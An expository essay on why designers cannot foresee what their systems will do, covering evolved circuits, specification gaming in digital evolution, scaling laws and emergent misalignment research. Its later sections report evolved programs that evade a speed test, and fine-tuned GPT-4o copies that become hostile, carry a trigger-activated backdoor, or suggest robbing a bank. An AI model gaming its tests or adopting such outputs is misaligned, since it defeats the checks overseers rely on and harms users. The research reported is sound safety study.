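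The claim about causes is true of any digital computer that is working properly. But the designer need not have chosen everything that goes in. Samuel's program also played human opponents, whose moves he did not choose, and some of the input to Ashby's machine comes from radioactive decay. The claim also does not distinguish machines from people, unless human choices have no causes. Someone can accept that a composer's education and brain caused a symphony and still say that the composer originated it. If causes do not rule out originality in people, they do not rule it out in machines either, so Samuel needed a further argument.

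Whether the designer could have foreseen the output depends on how much calculation counts as foresight. In principle, Samuel could have calculated every coefficient by hand, given the moves of any human opponents. But the IBM 704 can do about 346 million additions in eight hours. At one addition a second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, Samuel would need 48 years to do the same, and he would be running the program on paper, which is hardly foresight. He also failed to foresee things that mattered much more to him than single coefficients. Early versions of the program swung between different scorings because they compared new scores with ones calculated before the last adjustment. So on any useful meaning of "foreseen", the claim is false, and Wiener was right that being able to understand something eventually is not enough.

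Samuel's argument was stronger about aims. His program played to win because he had fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term. He pointed out that with the sign reversed, the program would play to lose its pieces and would get better at this as it learned. The learned coefficients were judgments he had never made himself, so calling them his intentions stretches the word, but they were all means to the goal he had set, and none competed with it.

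Wiener could have accepted all this, because his warning did not depend on machines having aims of their own. He warned that a machine could do exactly what its designer specified and still produce a result the designer would badly want to prevent. One of his examples was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Another was a machine that learned strategy from war games, which might win on points while destroying the nation if the scoring rules left out national survival. People therefore need to be sure, Wiener wrote, that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

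In an essay of the early 1950s, Wiener wrote that the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, found the essay level-headed on the whole, but he counted this view among the reasons for Wiener's "complacency" at the time and added that Wiener could not have foreseen how far computers would develop. He also called the fears in Wiener's later work largely unjustified. But Wiener's earlier and later positions are compatible, because a badly chosen purpose is a human shortcoming, and a faster and more capable machine increases the harm it does.

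Samuel's claim about aims also depends on how his program was built. Anyone can read the piece-advantage term in the finished program. In MENACE, the goal appears only in the rule for adding beads, so once Brooks had switched learning off, nothing in the boxes represented winning. The copy he trained against perfect play had learned only to avoid losing, even though the rule rewarded a win more than a draw, and an observer who saw it play would have guessed that Brooks wanted a machine that draws.

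Near the end of his reply, Samuel mentioned an apparent exception to his argument, the "neural net" machines that some researchers hoped to train by reward and punishment. He wrote that nobody would know their internal connections, so their exact behaviour would be unpredictable and potentially dangerous. The largest nets of the time were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, and he did not think them a threat. If they ever became practical, he wrote, people would have to study their implications much more closely than he or Wiener had.

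### Testing for surprise

Turing and his critics both treated surprise as something everyone recognises. In 1999, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, tried to make it precise. Researchers in artificial life, who build systems that behave like living things, were calling almost any unexpected result "emergent", and the three authors wanted a stricter rule. Their test has three conditions:

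- **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts, in a language L1.
- **Observation.** The observer knows the design fully, but describes the running system's large-scale behaviour in a language L2.
- **Surprise.** L1 and L2 are different, and the observer does not find it obvious how the interactions described in L1 cause the behaviour described in L2.

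The second condition excludes the stranger who tries to guess the replies of Turing's number program, because they have not seen the design. It does not exclude Turing when he gets a voltage wrong, but his surprise disappears as soon as he checks. Ronald and colleagues care about how hard the observer has to work to get from one language to the other.

One system that passes is an imaginary ant that Christopher Langton, the designer of the self-reproducing loop, placed on a grid of black and white squares. When the ant lands on a white square, it paints the square black and turns right. On a black square, it paints the square white and turns left. If the grid starts out all white, the ant wanders without an obvious pattern for about 10,000 steps, then begins to build a "highway", a diagonal strip that repeats every 104 steps and never ends. Nothing in the rules describes a highway, and knowing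 them perfectly does not make it any easier to predict.

A robot that follows walls fails the test. Its designer gave it one behaviour that steers towards walls and another that avoids obstacles. "Following a wall" belongs to L2, but anyone who knows both behaviours can quickly work out that together they keep the robot moving alongside the wall.

Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, applied the test to neural networks that sort patterns into classes. L1 consists of the units, connections and weights, and L2 of inputs and the classes the network assigns them. They imagine an engineer whose network recognises 98.5 per cent of faces in the laboratory but 2.3 per cent at the entrance to city hall. She works out, in L2, that the lighting caused the failure. She does not know how to explain it in terms of weights, and can only retrain the network on site.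 Ronald and Sipper call the engineer's normal situation "unsurprising surprise". She expects the network to work, and has tested how often it does, but is surprised again every time she thinks hard about why it works.

### When surprise fades

Ronald and colleagues accept the obvious objection that the test's result depends on who is watching and when. Simulated birds that steer by three simple rules form flocks that part around an obstacle and join up again. In 1987 this counted as a clear case of emergence. By 1999 the method was so common in computer graphics that, they suggest, the same simulation no longer passed the test.

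Surprise can depend on the observer without being arbitrary. Whether a lock is hard to pick also depends on who is picking it and with what tools, but once these are specified, the question has a definite answer. *Detection and emergence* (Bonabeau and Dessalles, 1997) similarly includes the observer's role in its definition of emergence. An observer can also record her expectations before the system runs, as Ronald and colleagues suggest. If she gives each possible outcome a probability p, information theory measures her surprise at the one that occurs as −log₂ p. An outcome she gave a probability of 1/2 produces 1 bit of surprise, and one she gave a probability of 1/1,024 produces 10 bits.

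The flocking example reveals a different problem. Surprise can fade because an observer learns why the rules produce a flock, or just because the observer gets used to seeing flocks. Only the first connects L1 to L2. People who have read about Langton's ant expect it to build a highway, for example, but nobody has proved that it does so from every starting pattern with finitely many black squares. As the test's third condition is worded, familiarity alone should not have made flocking fail the test.

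The philosopher Mark Bedau defined emergence without reference to an observer in *Weak Emergence* (1997). By his definition, a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the system's external conditions, but can be derived only by simulating the system. This requires that no other derivation exist, not merely that nobody has found one. Weak emergence doesn't require anything mysterious, since the rules for the parts produce everything.

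One of his examples comes from the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. It is easy to prove that a square of four live cells lasts for ever, since each live cell has three live neighbours and no dead cell has more than two. But the R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, grows, breaks up and throws off small moving patterns for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and the only known way to find that number is to run the pattern.

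Surprise and weak emergence can come apart:

| Behaviour | Surprising to someone who knows the rules? | Weakly emergent? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot follows a wall | No | No |
| Rule 90 has only two live cells after 1,048,576 steps | Yes, until she learns the shortcut | No, because a formula gives the answer |
| The R-pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle | Not once she has read the number | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
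| Langton's ant builds a highway | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

Bedau's definition gives the same answer for every observer, but it is hard to apply because showing that a behaviour is weakly emergent requires a proof that no shortcut exists. Such proofs are rare, as they are for Wolfram's computational irreducibility. Surprise is easy to establish, but it depends on the particular observer. It is still often the more useful test for a designer deciding whether to switch a machine on, because a shortcut that nobody has found can't inform that decision.

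Both ideas apply to one behaviour at a time, not to a whole system. Samuel's design made it obvious that his program would play to keep more pieces than its opponent. But he had to let it play to find out which of the 38 terms would end up with the largest coefficient.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

People can sometimes predict how a game will end without predicting the moves. A beginner who watches a world champion play a club player cannot guess the champion's next move, but can be nearly certain who will win. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what this belief consists of, since a weak player's best guess at the next move would be the same for either of two stronger players. He answered that the belief is about the outcome, namely that the champion's moves, whatever they are, will lead to positions in which the champion wins.

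A designer whose program plays better than he does cannot predict all of its moves unaided. If he could, he could play them himself and would be just as strong. He can still easily predict many single moves, such as a forced recapture, and a weak player with a strong computer can predict more. But he should expect to be wrong about some of the program's moves, and those may be the ones that beat him.

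The forecast can be precise. Chess organisations give each player a rating, using a system that the physicist Arpad Elo developed around 1960. In its common form, if player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A player rated 400 points higher than the opponent should therefore score 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91 per game, and about 9 points in a match of ten. The ratings come from past results. They contain nothing about how either player thinks, and it makes no difference whether one of them is a machine.

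Such a forecast is only as reliable as the record behind it. Because the program beat Nealey in a single game in 1962, newspapers and even scientists came to believe that computers had mastered checkers. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight, according to the University of Alberta page. People could learn far more about how well the program played from those eight results than from studying its most brilliant-looking move.

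The forecast also covers only what the score measures. In chess that is nearly everything the players care about, so the forecast leaves out little. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory run by a program that maximises production. Anyone can predict that it will make a great many bottles, without knowing which machines will run at what speed. But the program's measure of success counts bottles, not sales, so the owner could not tell from a forecast based on it that he will go bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles nobody will buy.

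## Evolved and self-organised systems examined after they worked

A high score shows that a system did well, but not how. Samuel could find much of the explanation in his program's list of terms. Engineers who use artificial evolution often have no such list, and some have had to study the systems they evolved the way a biologist studies an unfamiliar animal.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

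A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip that becomes a different circuit when a computer loads new settings into it. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the first circuit evolved directly on such a chip. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a 10 by 10 corner of a chip with 64 by 64 cells. Each cell takes signals from its four neighbours, combines two or three of them by a logical function, and passes signals on. A string of 1,800 bits sets the functions and connections of all 100 cells.

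Thompson wanted a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this trivial, because the circuit could have timed each wave, but he provided none. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one wave of the faster tone lasts about 100,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible.

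A computer began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and averaged the output voltage for each tone. Each string's score was the size of the difference between the two averages. The computer copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 from high-ranking parents, usually by recombining two, and flipped an average of 2.7 digits in each.

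An earlier version of the score registered only whether the output was above or below the chip's threshold for a logical 1, and evolution made no progress with it. The new score was at first slightly above zero for circuits that just connected the input to the output, because the equipment measured the two tones slightly differently. Evolution got stuck on these circuits until Thompson added correction factors that reduced their score to zero.

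After 220 generations, the best circuit still mostly copied its input. By generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that Thompson thought a digital designer would find utterly absurd. By generation 2,800, the two tones had swapped voltages, which didn't affect the score because only the size of the voltage difference counted. The last stray pulses disappeared around generation 4,100. The full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project.

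### Cells that mattered without a connection

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson had a program fix cells at constant values, one after another, and undo any change that made the circuit worse. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output. Fixing most of the unconnected cells caused only small faults, such as an occasional unwanted pulse. But fixing the function of one cell crippled the circuit, although no neighbour used the result of that function. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetically.

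The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10 °C that the chip had experienced during evolution. But when Thompson heated it to 43 °C and cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output in each case became unsteady for one of the tones.

When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model. Unlike von Neumann's tape, the 1,800 digits were therefore not a complete blueprint, because the circuit's performance also depended on the particular piece of silicon.

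### What Thompson and Layzell could explain

Thompson and Paul Layzell later drew the circuit as a diagram of ordinary logic gates and found that a high input breaks the feedback loops in most of it. Those parts settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds and stay there until the input falls.

The output changes only after the input falls, and which way it goes depends on how long the input was high, which is about 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. The circuit gives the right answer within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, yet Thompson and Layzell found no activity in it while the input was high. Power consumption dropped to its resting level, and signals they routed out of the chip stayed constant. They also built a detector from two cells to catch pulses too short to observe from outside, but it caught none.

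The researchers never established what preserves the length of the pulse. They guessed that it was a stray capacitance, an unintended store of charge that slowly fills or drains while the input is high. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced the behaviour.

They could explain most of the rest. The unknown effect changes how one group of loops begins to oscillate when the input falls, and two other groups turn that difference into a steady output. The timing of the signals between the groups is critical. The puzzling unconnected cells all lie on or beside the paths of those signals, and disturbing these cells probably changes the signal delays.

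This partial explanation was enough to answer the important engineering question of whether the circuit would keep working over long periods. Evolution had tested each circuit for five seconds at a time, so it could have produced one that worked for months and then failed. But every wave of the input returns the loops to the same fixed state, which makes a slow build-up of problems very unlikely. Analysis therefore gave an assurance that testing could have given only by running for just as long, although Ronald and Sipper thought that extremely rigorous testing was the only acceptable way to gain confidence in products of this kind.

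### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Thompson's circuit used physical effects inside the chip. In *The Evolved Radio*, Bird and Layzell (2002) describe circuits that also used their surroundings. Layzell had built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in almost any way by setting switches. He wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but he left capacitors out.

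Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so evolution had nothing to select. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, and added a larger reward for a steady frequency near the target. Ten of his 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of 25 kHz.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and these waves were steady enough over the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. The output voltage also rose when someone brought a hand close.

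Real oscillators also depended on equipment in the laboratory. In earlier experiments, some circuits stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them. He suspected that the oscilloscope gave current a path to ground. A simulation that included it as a resistor worked, which supported his explanation. Other oscillators ran until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order.

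The environment is part of any construction procedure, and Layzell had fixed much more of it than he realised. He had chosen the transistors, the switches and the score, but the computers and the soldering iron were also present in every test, so the evolved circuits could depend on them. He never worked out exactly how the successful oscillators kept time. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 per cent.

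Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to get a new kind of sensor like this from a simulation, because the programmer has to specify in advance how the surroundings can affect the circuit. That is a good reason to expect fewer hidden influences in software, although programmers do not always notice everything they have specified.

### High scores for the wrong reason

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures for anecdotes about surprising results, and published 32 of the 90 submissions in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Because the anecdotes were solicited and selected, they show how such surprises happen but give no reliable idea of how often.

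Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that did not move. He then scored creatures by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on top of a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. It scored nearly ten times better than a real jumper, and Krcah discovered why when he watched it move.

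In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected slow progress but got nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The software was applying forces so large that the values overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot, so a landing that would have destroyed both counted as ideal.

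Charles Ofria worked with self-copying programs that compete for space, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. His system measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test gave every mutant the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

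Ofria made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, but speeds still rose. Programs now performed the tasks that earned them extra speed only some of the time, at random. A program that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking speeds along each line of descent and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

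All three researchers found out what was earning the high scores, whereas Thompson and Layzell never fully identified their timing mechanism. Working in software made this easier, because everything that could affect the result was in the code, and the researchers could repeat or change any part of it. But they did not explain how the products themselves worked. Krcah could see that the pole was falling over without knowing what controlled the kick.

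### Programs that nobody wrote

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) used no score. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each 64 random bytes long. In their language, BFF, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. These move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or mark the ends of a loop.

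In each epoch, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair into one 128-byte program, runs it for a limited time and splits it in half again. Each program is stored in the memory it reads and writes, so it can rewrite itself and its partner. The computer also changes a small share of the bytes at random.

Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. One that the researchers extracted is a short loop that copies a byte, moves one pointer right and the other left, and repeats. This writes the copy backwards, but the program is a palindrome, so the copy works. Von Neumann's reproducer used a separate description partly because inspecting a machine can disturb it. Reading a byte does not change it, so this replicator can copy itself directly.

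The team then tested whether luck in the random starting bytes could explain the result. They stopped 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found that replicators had taken over in only three. When they planted one handwritten replicator in each soup, it took over in 22 per cent of runs of the same length. If more than a few soups had started with a replicator, there should have been more than three takeovers. Removing the random mutations made little difference. When the team also fixed the pairings in advance, the share of long runs with a takeover rose to about 50 per cent. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

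Two years later, a group that included two of the same researchers revised that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier experiments detected replicators only once they had taken over, not when the first one appeared. Their new test runs a single program beside random bytes, takes whatever ends up in their place, runs that beside new random bytes, and so on for five rounds. A program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes survive reliably across parallel trials.

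With this test, they compared the soup with plain random sampling, in which programs never meet.

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs run in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
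| The same, with the value 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators. It is still necessary for a takeover, since a program that never meets another cannot spread. The comparison gives random sampling some help, because the researchers knew that instructions are useful and added the value 64, which helps a program place its two pointers exactly one program length apart. When all bytes were equally likely, running programs in pairs found replicators about six times faster than sampling did. But sampling with the soup's own mix of bytes was faster still, so a better mix is enough to account for the advantage of running programs in pairs. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), John Koza had earlier found self-replicating programs in another language, Lisp,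 by random search.

The 2024 team knew every rule of the soup and, by tagging each byte, had traced the first replicator in one run to a single program at around epoch 2,355. The rules and this history were not enough to explain why replicators arise, because only a comparison with another procedure could show what would have happened without the interactions.

No one can yet predict which languages will produce replicators. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions, although replicators they planted often took over. The shortest replicator they could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. In a version of Forth that allows a one-byte replicator, replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. The team suspects that the length of the shortest replicator matters a great deal but is not the only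 factor.

### Learned rules made of logic gates

In the soup, researchers supply the rules and wait to see what forms. They can also choose the pattern first and have a computer learn rules that produce it. Earlier researchers did this by putting a neural network in every cell of a cellular automaton, which worked well, but the learned rules were hard to interpret. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) replaced the neural network with logic gates.

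Each gate can compute any of the 16 functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. The wiring stays fixed, and training selects each gate's function. Training by small adjustments needs values between 0 and 1, so each function has a smooth version. "A and B" becomes a × b, and "one or the other but not both" becomes a + b − 2ab. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, these give 0.72 and 0.26.

During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 functions. Suppose "and" gives 0.72 and "one or the other but not both" gives 0.26. A gate that is 70 per cent the first and 30 per cent the second outputs 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.26, or about 0.58. If a higher output would reduce the error, training shifts the mixture towards "and". At the end, each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight, and the result is an ordinary digital circuit.

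The researchers first trained a circuit on the Game of Life. A cell's next state depends on nine cells, which have 512 possible combinations, and the training data included all of them. The finished circuit got all 512 right, so it follows the rule exactly on a grid of any size. Of its 3,199 gates, 336 did more than pass a signal along. It is easy to say what each of those gates does, but 336 gates are a cumbersome way to express a two-sentence rule. The exact circuit also provides no shortcut for predicting how a pattern such as the R-pentomino will develop.

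A second circuit learned to turn a random 16 by 16 grid into a checkerboard within 20 steps. The researchers scored only the final grid, so training determined the steps in between. The circuit used 22 active gates, of which only five remained after the researchers removed those with no connection to the output.

Even this tiny circuit surprised the researchers when they ran it. The checkerboard spread from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the set-up favoured a direction. The circuit also worked on a grid four times larger when given four times as many steps, and it repaired the pattern after the researchers disabled a block of cells and later switched them back on. They had not trained it to do either.

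Thompson's chip and these automata are nominally built from almost the same parts, since his cells could also perform any logical function of two inputs. But Miotti and colleagues ran their gates in software, in separate steps and with fixed wiring, so the gate diagram shows everything that affects the next state. Thompson let signals circulate freely through real transistors, and his circuit works because of an effect that a logic diagram of it leaves out.

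Restricting the parts in this way can rule out useful designs. Thompson observed that human designers divide a circuit into parts and limit how the parts interact because they could not otherwise work out what it will do. Evolution on a real chip doesn't need those limits, and without them it produced a circuit that distinguished the tones with 32 cells and no clock. Bird and Layzell likewise accept that constraints would make evolved circuits easier to understand, but would sacrifice any advantages of unconventional design.

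Thompson proposed instead to keep evolution's freedom but score each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that evolution could not rely on the peculiarities of one chip. If this worked, an engineer could trust the circuit under more conditions, but would not necessarily know any more about how it told the tones apart.

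## How far a trained model's behaviour can be predicted

Developers of large language models rely on tests, as Thompson did with his circuits, but they also want forecasts before training, because a large training run costs too much to repeat. They can predict a model's average error fairly well before it is trained, but they find it much harder to predict whether it will be able to do long division or whether it will advise someone to rob a bank.

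### Forecasting the average error

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. If it assigned probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. This is information theory's measure of surprise, with the natural logarithm in place of log₂. The model's overall loss is the average of its losses on the tokens in a large body of text.

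Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model sees in training. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The five constants (E, A, B, α and β) come from fitting the formula to finished training runs, so the formula does not explain why loss falls this way.

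A corrected fit from 2024 gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the formula gives the following losses for two models from the AI company DeepMind.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| A/N^α | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| B/D^β | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
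| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Hoffmann and colleagues predicted from smaller training runs that a language model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on four times as much text, would outperform it. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text, so the two models needed about the same amount of computation. The researchers trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Gopher had been trained on too little text for its size, which hurt its performance more than its extra parameters helped. The prediction held at nearly 200 times the computation of the largest runs in one of their analyses, which used 3 × 10²¹ operations.

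The formula also shows how quickly returns diminish. Halving A/N^α takes about 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving B/D^β takes about 6.7 times as much text.

The constants that Hoffmann's team published were less reliable than their forecast. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a graph and refitted the formula.

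| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop before it found the best values. Correcting the mistake raises the best model size for Gopher's budget from 40 billion parameters to about 72 billion, close to Chinchilla's size and to the results of the team's two other methods. The original paper had also given one exponent a range of only 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have needed about 600,000 training runs.

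*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the practical advice to increase parameters and text in equal proportion. Researchers still fit the same formula, as in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), but it becomes less accurate far outside the range of the data it was fitted to. In one set of runs in *Skaling* (2026), its error there is about three times as large as inside the range. A newer formula nearly halves the error inside the range but is hardly better far outside it.

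### From average error to particular abilities

The scaling law predicts a model's average loss over all kinds of text. That prediction can be right and still leave out what a designer cares about, as can the coarse values that Israeli and Goldenfeld gave to blocks of cells. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives to the right answers rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The model has learned to do those sums, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0005, too little to notice in a fitted curve.

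Small differences in loss can also accompany large differences in test scores, which the formula does not predict. Its predicted losses for Gopher and Chinchilla correspond to typical probabilities of 13.5 and 13.9 per cent for the correct token. Yet on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it has the same independent chance of getting each digit right, its score is that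 chance to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per digit | Share of whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per digit can therefore improve steadily while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Anyone tracking accuracy per digit could have predicted the rise. But a model that gets eight digits in ten right is of little use to someone who needs the whole number, and the scaling law does not give the accuracy per digit. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that changing the scoring does not always remove the jump.

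Lourie and colleagues also measured how common irregular progress is. They checked 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether performance on each improved smoothly as loss fell, meaning that a straight line would fit after a simple transformation. It did on 18 tasks (39 per cent). On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated too much to fit a line, or showed no trend.

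Apparently minor choices in how models were tested changed the results. Two studies tested models on the same common-sense questions, and one found a clean trend while the other found an irregular curve. The studies differed in details such as how many answers the models could choose from. On another task, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text changed which of two training collections seemed better.

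The 39 per cent figure depends on which tasks the earlier study included, so it is not a general rate. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable. For now, they advise developers to check that a trend exists for their own task and set-up before relying on it. Even then, a smooth trend among small models does not rule out a break at a larger size.

### Narrow training with broad effects

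A scaling law assumes that the construction procedure stays the same except for its size. Developers also change the data, and this can alter behaviour that seems unrelated to the change. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it.

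The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. When one of them asked for three philosophical thoughts, the reply included "Humans should be enslaved by AI", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). On eight questions selected to show the effect, about 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, meaning roughly harmful or hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment.

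Their controls showed that fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. A model trained on secure answers did not change in this way. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure answers after the researchers rewrote the requests so that the user wanted flawed code for a computer security class, which meant the assistant was not deceiving anyone. In another experiment, the training answers contained flaws only when the request included a particular trigger. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that this model seemed normal without the trigger and badly misaligned with it.

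The team had found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they gave AI safety researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked them to rate how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who led the project, reported that the respondents found the real results highly surprising. This is better evidence than the team's own surprise, because the respondents gave their ratings before they knew what had happened. Ronald and colleagues had similarly suggested that observers record their expectations.

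Training data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained copies of GPT-4o on correct answers, obviously wrong answers or subtly wrong ones. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad advice about cars listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

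Training by reward also produced the effect, although a reward carries much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the original training had already made general misbehaviour easy to learn. They suggest that the model learned a set of characters, or personas, from the original training text, and that training on bad answers strengthens a "toxic persona" instead of just a habit of writing bad code. They found an internal pattern that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less common.

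*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four models whose weights are public, and links these patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Other researchers explain emergent misalignment by the intentions that the training examples imply, or by properties of training itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) treats the question as open, because each explanation rests on a different combination of models, data and tests.

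The size of the effect is also hard to determine. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found increases of 13 to 23 percentage points on three of its tests, but it cites another study that found no effect in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment in all four model families it tested after training on insecure code. *Position* (2026) classed 5.9 per cent of models' coherent answers as misaligned after fine-tuning on unusual but harmless preferences about art, and 4.5 per cent after fine-tuning on toilet humour. These rates are about as high as one earlier study found after training on insecure code.

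The effect of corrective training is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues used about 200 good examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery in other models but attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

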